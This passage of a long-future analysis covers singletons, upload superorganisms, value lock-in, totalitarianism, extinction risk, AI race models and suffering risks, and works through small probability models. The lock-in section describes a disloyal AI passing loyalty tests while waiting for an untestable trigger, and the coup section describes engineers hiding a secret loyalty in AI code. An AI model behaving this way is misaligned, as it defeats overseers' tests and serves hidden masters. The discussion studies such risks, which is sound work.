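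Finally, competition could end in one winning coalition. Suppose three powers hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's strength, and the stronger side always wins a war. The two weaker powers could defeat the strongest together. But the weakest would then be alone with a stronger partner, so it should refuse to join unless that partner can make a promise it cannot break. The permanent commitments in Bostrom's 2004 essay would provide such a promise. A winning coalition bound by them has no outside rivals and cannot break up, so it is a singleton even if none of its members wanted one.

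### Uploads that act as one

Uploads might find it unusually easy to make such commitments. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some might accept deletion because they believe that a person survives as long as a similar enough copy does, which would make deletion no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might be loyal to the group as a soldier is to her country.

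Being willing to delete copies freely makes a superorganism more productive, and when wages are close to subsistence, a modest advantage is enough to price other uploads out of the market. That willingness would also help in war. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could soon replace the lost members with copies on new hardware. It would regard the loss as no worse than a normal day's deletions, so fear of retaliation might do little to deter it.

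The same methods could staff a government. A state could test one loyal officer exhaustively, save a copy of her, and run billions of copies as its soldiers, police and officials. It would replace each copy with a fresh one before her views could change. Two states that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams whose members, drawn from both sides, could each raise the alarm independently. The teams would send only short, public messages, and regular resets would erase the inspectors' memory of whatever else they had seen. Inspectors could then look at almost everything without carrying military secrets home, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security. Shulman thinks such an arrangement could grow into a global singleton as more superorganisms joined.

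Hanson was not persuaded, and replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He observed that both evolution and human organisations achieve much more loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The parts of a brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. He expects the parts of any large system to adapt to different conditions and their values to diverge as a result. A copy trained as an engineer and another trained as a lawyer can't simply merge, so a group that keeps returning to one saved mind loses much of what its members learn. He also thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains more efficiently. He concludes that organisations of uploads would be at most somewhat larger than today's organisations.

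Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that market competition alone would produce a world-sized superorganism. It is a weaker objection to the inspection teams, because their members don't have to agree about much as long as each side's inspectors will report a violation.

### How a singleton could keep its aims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume that it is cleverer than people. They call a feature of the long-term future locked in at some time if there was real uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards.

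The institution has to store its aims without losing any detail. Written records leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But the institution could store whole minds that understand its aims and consult them when a hard case came up. Errors in storage are easy to control. Suppose that each copy of a bit of data has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, and that the system then resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

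3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven it is less than 1 in 2 billion. These figures assume that copies fail independently. A meteor would destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

The institution then needs enforcers who share its aims. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials with wishes of their own, but AGI systems could do everything the institution needs to survive. Giving an AI system exactly the aims one wants is still an unsolved problem, called the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of it, because human-level systems would be good enough and the institution could ban competing designs, which would let it use slow, expensive methods to check its own.

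One way to test a system's loyalty is to simulate crises and see how copies of it behave. A disloyal system might pass every test while waiting for a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever they receive an unprecedented input of this sort, and developing tools that read the systems' thoughts directly.

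Even a perfectly stored mind may change its values once it starts learning about the world. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start several copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and have them discuss it. Less-informed copies could also question better-informed ones and report any views that seemed to contradict the original aims. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If some argument kept changing the minds of loyal systems, the institution could keep them away from it. In the extreme, it could halt all philosophy and technological progress so that fewer new questions arose.

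Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural existential risk to humanity is about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same in every century, the chance of surviving for a million years would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A machine civilisation should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes become global threats mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until it settled. The ageing sun will kill all plants and animals on Earth in one or two billion years and eventually swallow the planet, so a longer-lived institution would have to spread into space.

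The remaining threat is rebels. At most, the institution might assign a loyal AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. If the price fell tenfold in each of the next three decades, which is within the historical range, constant surveillance would cost about $88 per person per year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such thorough surveillance would be necessary. They think it might be enough to stop people from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space that the institution doesn't yet govern.

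They mainly discuss what is feasible and say much less about what is likely. They argue that if powers holding the great bulk of the world's wealth and weapons created such an institution together and let it defend itself, it could keep to its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution that stays there can accept complete stagnation. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that this deserves a probability of at least 20%. They are least sure about keeping the enforcers loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of drift.

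### From ten years of power to a million

The founders of a singleton may only want to stay in office for a while, but MacAskill argues that a short period of secure power can grow into a very long one. A world government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

How well this works depends on whether the risk of losing power falls as the periods lengthen. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10% chance of falling in each. It then has about a 17% chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

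Some of MacAskill's mechanisms would work without a central, machine-enforced constitution. Rulers who don't age need no successors. If Stalin had been able to upload himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Mortal rulers could choose the next generation's preferences, and a dictator who had designed his subjects to support him wouldn't have to spy on them. People might also edit themselves so they can never doubt their religion or party, perhaps because their neighbours expect proof of loyalty. Once a civilisation has invented every major technology, no further invention can unseat whoever is in charge.

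Values could also become permanent without a singleton. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may hold them indefinitely, so the initial division of space could settle the long-term balance of power. MacAskill personally estimates that, in expectation, events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He is not confident that such events will happen.

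### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that ageless organisations still change and decay. This should be a greater concern for a singleton than for a firm, because a decaying firm loses its customers to a better-run competitor, while a singleton has no competitor and must notice and repair its own faults. A commenter on Hanson's post blamed corporate decay on arrogance, bureaucracy, complacency, and the loss of founders and the secrets behind a firm's success. A singleton run by copies of its founders might keep them and their knowledge, but it could easily become complacent.

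A singleton that becomes incompetent might keep its position, since everyone under it would be weaker still, but one whose enforcers become disloyal might fall quickly. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* mainly protect against disloyalty. Resetting an official restores her original opinions, but it won't help if those opinions have become a poor guide to running a civilisation that has grown a thousand times larger.

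Ending ageing might also matter less than MacAskill suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons. But this estimate comes from a world where dictators face foreign enemies and disloyal generals, and a singleton with machine enforcers would face neither.

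Hanson's other objection was that any power dominating Earth's civilisation would meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the main exception to their argument, because they could already be stronger at first contact. But if settled territory is easy to defend, both sides might keep what they had. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only the nearest few dozen galaxies within reach, and a singleton that ruled such a group would never meet an outsider again. The prospect of aliens would be little comfort to people living under a bad singleton, since a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

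### Caplan on global totalitarianism

Caplan attributes the short lives of the twentieth century's totalitarian states mostly to luck rather than to their nature. The Nazi regime lasted less than thirteen years, but only military defeat removed it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was very secure even while millions starved. The Soviet Union and China changed because of later leaders. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping introduced market reforms in China, and the Soviet Union fell apart under Gorbachev.

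Caplan thinks these regimes moderated largely because their elites could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, but then it falls behind its neighbours, who may eventually be able to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because its officials would have no better-run country to compare with their own and nobody could overtake it if it stagnated. He adds that stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because a ban on all change is easier to apply correctly than a ban on whatever threatens the regime.

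Technology could also solve the succession problem. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, genetic screening might select for obedience, and life extension might keep the first leader in office. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of ordinary citizens would make much difference, since totalitarian states were already very stable while their leaders remained committed.

He gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 25% if the number of countries falls to one and 0.1% if the number doesn't decrease. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 10% under extensive government regulation and 3% if parents remain free to choose.

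Caplan describes these figures as guesswork. They rest on his reading of a few regimes, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The numbers also have an implication that he doesn't discuss. If a totalitarian world government requires that only one country is left, his probability of that happening must be:

0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

This seems low for someone who also says that world government will probably emerge over a few centuries, unless he expects countries to keep their formal independence under it.

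Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically. He fears that it would later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. He also warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the reason for creating a world government. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* similarly warns that totalitarians could capture institutions built to control dangerous technology, though it says such outcomes are not particularly likely. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

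His argument depends on human officials who can lose their faith. If machines could do all the work of government and stay loyal, the officials' beliefs would hardly matter, and 25% might be too low for a world with one government. On the other hand, the regimes he studied were totalitarian from early on, so they are little evidence of how often a stable democracy without neighbours would turn into a tyranny.

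### Failures without a police state

A singleton could waste or ruin the future without resembling any of Caplan's examples. Its makers might specify its aims wrongly. Suppose the founders of the upload city want to protect music lovers from workaholics, so they tell a machine to preserve the kinds of mind that now live there. The machine then treats every new emotion as a threat and forbids it. Tests would reveal the mistake only if somebody thought to include a new emotion.

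Aims that seem compatible at first may also conflict later. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution meant to keep its power, obey a human population, and avoid interfering too much with people's beliefs. If a new technology leads people to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up at least one of these aims, and its makers may never have specified which one it should give up.

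A small group could also seize a singleton whose aims were sound. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take power. A traditional coup needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse or talk. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient machines can replace all but ten of the officers, the chance rises to about 90%. Machines that protect a singleton from rebels would also protect anyone who gained control of them. A head of government might take control openly by making the machines answer to her alone, and an engineer might take it secretly by hiding a different loyalty in their code.

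Whoever wins such a struggle is unlikely to be an average person. MacAskill thinks that likely global dictators would more often be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. Suppose that 1% of people have a character of this kind and that each of them is twenty times as likely as anyone else to come out on top. The chance that the winner is one of them is:

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.17

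Such a ruler might be cruel. Even a kinder dictator would be hard to correct, because he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

A singleton could stagnate even under a good ruler. Like Caplan's totalitarians, the guardians of a good constitution might forbid new ideas because it is hard to know in advance which ones will undermine the existing order. The value lost would depend on when progress stopped. A civilisation that stopped developing technology before it could leave the Earth would die with the planet.

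Honest moral error is harder to guard against, because careful founders may still be wrong. Suppose the founders of the upload city sincerely believe that copies who exist for only an hour have no interests that count, and write this into its constitution. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations replacing old ones. A city whose residents never die and design their children to share their views would lose this way of correcting its mistakes.

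Finnveden and colleagues think all institutions that keep doing philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way. If they did, and if that behaviour were good, a singleton that had made a mistake would discover it as long as it kept doing philosophy. But people who are certain of their values see little reason to keep questioning them. MacAskill's "long reflection" is meant to keep them questioning, but Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect the reflection might itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

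### Safeguards inside a singleton

Constitutions guard against bad rulers by dividing power, limiting how long decisions last and letting people leave. In a singleton, these safeguards must not prevent the central power from stopping rivals.

Dividing power is compatible with this, because the agency at the top can have several parts, as a democratic government does. Suppose that five councils must vote on any use of force. Each has a 10% chance of approving an attack on innocent people, and a 10% chance of failing to approve action against a real rival. If the councils err independently, the results are:

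| Approvals needed | Chance of approving an abuse | Chance of failing to stop a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, whereas unanimity makes the singleton too weak to rely on. This result depends heavily on the councils being independent. Five councils using copies of the same AI system would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would need different systems, which would be harder to check. Shulman's mixed inspection teams have an advantage here, because their members come from lineages that don't trust each other.

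Temporary commitments are more difficult. Ordinary laws can expire without weakening the singleton, and regular renewal would let later generations correct their founders' mistakes. But if the monopoly on force has an expiry date, potential rivals have a reason to prepare for it and officials have a reason to cancel it. "Lock-in escape velocity" describes how the officials might succeed. Machines could in principle enforce the date against them, since the AGI systems in *AGI and Lock-in* stop pursuing their aims when those aims imply that they should, but nobody could be sure beforehand that the machines would step down.

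A less demanding plan would keep the monopoly on force but leave most other things open to revision. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A singleton that can prevent any revolution could still let its citizens vote for a different government. How well this protects people depends on how well the voters can judge. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that voter ignorance would be an even worse problem under a world government than in national democracies. Voting would also offer no protection if the government had designed the voters to agree with it.

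Exit rights conflict most directly with the power to stop rivals. Caplan values competition between governments partly because governments must treat people well to keep them, and the Cato Institute objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". A singleton could let its citizens move freely between provinces with different laws, so that provinces had to compete for residents and everyone could see which policies worked. But the singleton itself would face much less pressure, because its own rules would apply in every province.

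A right to leave would put pressure on the singleton. But Finnveden and colleagues expect that a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised space travel, because emigrants could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. By Bostrom's definition, the singleton would cease to exist as soon as there was an independent colony within reach. Departures would probably stop being dangerous once the singleton controlled all the accessible resources in space, but by then emigrants would have nowhere to go. A compromise would be to reserve some star systems for settlers who want to govern themselves in everything except weapons and further expansion. They could escape most of the singleton's laws but would still have to admit its inspectors.

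## The risk of extinction and collapse in each future

Settlers might resent inspections, but if they can build whatever they like, they might build something that kills everyone. A singleton strong enough to stop them could make fatal mistakes of its own. Which danger is greater depends partly on whether a civilisation could recover from its mistakes.

### Extinction, collapse and recovery

A catastrophe might kill everybody, or it might leave survivors who have lost industry and perhaps farming too. Baum and colleagues trace what could happen to such survivors, who might stay in that condition, die out later or rebuild. (Whether some kinds of survival would be worse than extinction is a separate question.)

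Human extinction may be quite hard to cause. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000, and bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia. Baum and colleagues accept the argument that, without one decisive event, extinction would take a series of disasters. But a small group of survivors on a remote island could still die out generations later from disease or infighting.

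Survivors who lost farming would probably recover it, because they would have modern seeds, livestock and books. If they didn't recover it quickly, they might have to wait a long time for another suitable climate. People have had roughly modern mental abilities for at least 250,000 years but took up farming only in the present warm period, which has had an unusually stable climate. Warm periods occur roughly every 100,000 years, and perhaps only one in three is suitable for farming, though Baum and colleagues warn that the data are sparse.

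Industry is less certain to return. It began independently only once, in Britain, and may have required an unlikely combination of expensive labour, cheap energy and a scientific culture. The most accessible fossil fuels would be gone, although survivors could get power from rivers and metal from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues treat recovery and permanent loss as about equally likely once industry is gone. They tentatively expect later civilisations to be smaller than ours.

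A civilisation without any biological members could go extinct in a disaster that medieval farmers would have survived, because uploads can't run without industry. If the upload city lost its power stations and chip factories, all its residents would stop running once their hardware wore out. Saved copies would help only if somebody else rebuilt the computers.

A civilisation that does recover will eventually face the same dangers again. Suppose that each time a civilisation acquires some dangerous technology, it has a 50% chance of learning to control it, a 40% chance of a collapse followed by recovery, and a 10% chance of extinction or permanent collapse. The chance that it eventually succeeds is:

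0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The 40% chance of a recoverable collapse does not affect the final odds, because such a collapse only leads to another attempt. It would matter if the odds changed between attempts, for instance because the second civilisation was poorer or remembered what had destroyed the first. A recovered civilisation must also choose again between a singleton, controlled evolution and open evolution.

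### Inventions that a divided world cannot control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bombs destroy cities until society is too poor to build more, and the danger returns when people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

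Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention threatened extinction. Bostrom doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

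He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a city of a billion uploads, one in a million is a thousand residents. If the police stop each of them with 99.9% reliability, the chance that they stop them all is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

To raise this to 99.9%, they would have to stop each one with about 99.9999% reliability. A resident who wanted to destroy the city could also copy herself. Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective policing could protect a world like this, perhaps with cameras and microphones on everybody and software that scans for preparations. If this surveillance cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

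Policing individuals would not help if governments stood to gain from destruction. During the Cold War, nuclear submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If the submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first out of fear that the other would. A similar problem can arise when millions of people each do slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. In both cases, an authority or agreement has to bind governments themselves. A singleton could ban the weapon or the pollution.

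But a singleton can still misjudge a technology. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they wrongly assumed one form of lithium would contribute nothing. A singleton's scientists could make a similar mistake about an experiment that endangers the whole planet. They would at least have time to check, because a singleton has no rival to fear. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

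Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom offers no overall verdict on surveillance or global government. The hypothesis gives a reason to want them, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He also acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure.

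### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that stay put

Whether it is safer to have one decision-maker or many depends on how far the damage from a mistake would spread. Suppose that an experiment would in fact destroy the world, and that any competent authority has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A singleton would run the experiment with a probability of 5%. If twenty independent powers could each run it, the chance that at least one would do so is:

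1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

When many actors can each take a risky action without the others' agreement, the chance that at least one underestimates the harm and goes ahead grows with their number. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". It is a serious problem for open evolution, which could have billions of independent decision-makers.

Having many powers lowers the risk of extinction if each mistake harms only the power that makes it. Suppose each power has a 5% chance of adopting a kind of hardware that later fails and kills its inhabitants. A singleton that put everyone on the same hardware would have a 5% chance of killing them all. If twenty powers chose independently, the chance that all of them would fail is less than one in a trillion trillion. A cautious singleton could get much of this protection by requiring its provinces to use different hardware, but it would have to recognise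 the danger in advance.

Spreading through space is the most obvious way to keep mistakes local. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that an asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural existential risk is only about 1 in 10,000 per century, while the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Thorstad cites, puts total existential risk at 1 in 6 this century. People could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and a few Martian colonists probably couldn't stop a machine that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would have years to prepare for some dangers, but such settlements will take millennia to build.

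Free-riding would also weaken common defences under open evolution. If a system for detecting engineered diseases costs 10 units and is worth 100 to the whole world, each of twenty equal powers gains only 5 from it, so none of them would build it alone. A singleton would have reason to build it, because it would count the full 100 as its own gain.

But Thorstad doubts that unity would reduce risk enough. If a government that represents 5% of humanity came to represent everyone, survival would become at most twenty times as important to it. For the governments of China and India, which each represent more than 15%, it would become less than seven times as important. Some defences also create new risks. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, so some people who worry a great deal about extinction oppose developing such a machine. A singleton would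 have no rivals to misuse it, but its own officials still could.

### Racing

Competition can make people take risks they would all prefer to avoid. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI, and say the model also fits other technologies that give the winner a large advantage.

Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

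Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ per unit of safety. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is se/µ. The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore:

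1 − µ/(en), if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five. Knowledge can also raise the risk. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns how able every team is, because a leader with a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead.

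Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that every player's technology is in use and that the least restrained version determines the risk for all. A player who is more careful than the others becomes weaker without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore adopt the same restrictions, and only the most reckless player's preferences affect how strict these can be.

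In Polborn's model, a single developer would be safer than any group of rivals, but two rivals can be more dangerous than five, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. If the prize is worth a tenth of what each player would lose in a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker with five players than with two. But this result may not apply to open evolution, because it assumes newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. Among billions of uploads who edit their own minds, some will probably be very reckless. Polborn also finds that if a small advantage is decisive enough, players abandon all restraint even for a trivial prize.

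### Enforcement under controlled evolution

Controlled evolution reduces the risk of extinction only if whoever enforces its rules can also control dangerous technology. A tax that keeps workaholics from outcompeting music lovers, for example, doesn't stop anyone from building a bomb.

A singleton that permits controlled evolution could do this without planning everyone's life. Bostrom's argument requires only that it have the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. Residents of the upload city could still edit themselves and start businesses, and their variety would make it less likely that one hidden flaw killed them all. But they would depend on the central power's judgement about which technologies to ban.

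If rival powers enforce the rules by treaty, no single authority can impose its mistakes on everyone, but each power has to police its own territory. If ten powers each have a 1% chance per century of letting somebody release a disease that kills everyone, the combined risk is almost 10% per century. One power might refuse to monitor its citizens because it values their privacy, endangering all the others.

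Treaties are also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. A newly published discovery might leave only days to react. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance, keeping it mostly switched off, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. A future tyrant could seize the system, so building it could raise the risk of the permanent totalitarianism that Caplan feared.

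### How much risk a safer order would justify

If a singleton would be safer than a divided world, it might be worth accepting some danger to create one. *High risk, low reward* contains a simple model, credited to Ord, that can be used to estimate how much. It assumes that every century of civilisation has the same value v, that the risk of extinction per century is always r, and that nothing of value follows an existential catastrophe. A century counts only if civilisation survives it, so the value of the future is:

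V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 1%, the future is worth 99v. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v. Suppose that a divided world faces the higher risk, that a singleton would face the lower one, and that creating the singleton carries a one-off risk T of extinction. The attempt is worthwhile if:

(1 − T) × 999v > 99v

This holds for any T below about 90%. If a century under the singleton is worth only half as much, the singleton's future is worth 499.5v, and on these assumptions a civilisation should still accept any risk T below about 80%.

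That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the risk in a divided world never falls. Suppose a divided world would face a risk of 1% for five centuries and then learn to manage its dangers, cutting the risk permanently to 0.1%. Its future would be worth about 955v, and the largest acceptable transition risk would drop from 90% to 4.4%. Thorstad is sceptical of arguments for such a fall. For example, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the risk, and that countries tend to underfund safety that benefits everyone. But even a modest probability that a divided world would become safe by itself considerably lowers the largest acceptable transition risk.

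The limit also depends on assuming an endless horizon. If only the next thousand years count, the two futures are worth about 9.5v and 9.9v, and the limit is under 5%. It rises to about 34% if the next ten thousand years count. People may have good reasons to care about later centuries, but most of the argument's force comes from times that nobody can predict. According to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), the risk per century must stay below roughly two in a million for civilisation to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years.

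The fall from 1% to 0.1% is also invented. There is no existing estimate of how far a singleton would reduce the risk of extinction, and Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that a single power could end the dangerous period. Suppose that war and reckless competition account for 0.8 percentage points of the 1%, and unforeseeable accidents for the rest. A singleton that prevented both war and reckless competition would still face the 0.2% risk from accidents. If its own errors added 0.3 percentage points, the total would be 0.5%, its future would be worth 199v, and the limit would be about 50%. If its errors added 0.8 points or more, no transition risk would be worth taking for the sake of survival.

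The 90% limit applies to a choice between creating a singleton now and never creating one, but a civilisation could also wait. Suppose an attempt today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and another century of diplomacy would halve that risk. An attempt today is then worth 0.8 × 999v, or about 799v. Waiting is worth 0.99 × (v + 0.9 × 999v), or about 891v, even with an extra 1% risk in the meantime.

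### War over who rules

Much of the transition risk comes from war. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force would be risky when opponents have significant power. Rivals who expect to lose their independence permanently have the motive for preventive war that Fearon describes, and the would-be ruler has a reason to strike first.

Suppose that an attempt has a 40% chance of success and a 30% chance of starting a war, and that one in five such wars would end civilisation permanently. The result is then a singleton in 40% of cases, the end of civilisation in 6%, and a world that is still divided in the other 54%. With constant risks of 1% and 0.1%, the attempt is worth:

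0.40 × 999v + 0.54 × 99v ≈ 453v

This is far more than the 99v expected without an attempt. But if the divided world would have become safe after five centuries anyway, the attempt is worth about 915v, less than the 955v expected without it. Both figures exclude deaths in wars that civilisation survives.

A race to become the singleton could be dangerous even without violence. The loser may have to live under the winner permanently, so enmity (e) in the model by Armstrong and colleagues would probably be close to its maximum. Agreeing beforehand to share power would lower it. With two teams and µ = 1, reducing e from 1 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to about 17%, because losing the race would no longer be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

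Trying to prevent a singleton can also cause a war. If most of the world's powers were uniting peacefully, a power that attacked them to preserve its independence would start the kind of conflict the union was meant to prevent. Opposing every attempt to form a singleton is therefore not necessarily the cautious policy.

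## The risk of suffering in each future

A civilisation can escape extinction and still be worse than an empty universe if enough of the minds in it are in agony. Many people already accept that a single life can be worse than none. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients had mostly not experienced the conditions they were judging, but some people who do live with terrible conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it. If they are right about their own lives, a world that consists mainly of such lives can also be worse than an empty one.

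### Three kinds of outcome

Sotala and Gloor count an outcome as an s-risk only if the suffering is severe and vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. It needn't involve most of the population. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of these were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, about a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived.

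They distinguish three outcomes. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, the total suffering dwarfs all past suffering on Earth, even if only a small minority are miserable. In a *net suffering outcome*, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they outnumber happy ones over all of history. For example, a vast civilisation in which 1% of people live in torment has the first outcome. If the figure rises to 60% for a thousand years and then falls, the civilisation has the second as well. If the figure stays at 60% for nearly all of its history, the civilisation has all three.

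Suffering should be counted separately from lost value because the two can vary independently. The world of the mindless outsourcers loses almost everything of value, but nobody in it suffers. A future could also score 0.9 on a view that subtracts suffering from happiness and still contain more misery than there has ever been on Earth.

### Suffering under open evolution

Uploads earning subsistence wages need not be miserable, but competition would spread misery if frightened workers produced more than cheerful ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined work as running up a steep treadmill with no break until death, 49 years away.

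Sotala and Gloor use a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson to explain how workers might end up with bad feelings and few good ones. In her account, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions prompt open-ended activities such as play, through which people build skills and friendships. Sotala and Gloor apply this to a machine that designs its own workers, but a competitive employer would have a similar incentive, because it wants its workers to avoid mistakes and may not care whether they form friendships.

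Limited evidence links pain to learning. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes mice that learned better after researchers gave them extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. The mice were also more sensitive to pain, and blocking the receptor reduces both pain and learning. But Pearce suggests that a second genetic change could dull the pain, so the connection may be an accident of biology. He has also proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss". A worker with such a mind would feel wonderful when things went well and merely good when they went badly. If these workers cost no more than frightened ones, competition would not favour fear.

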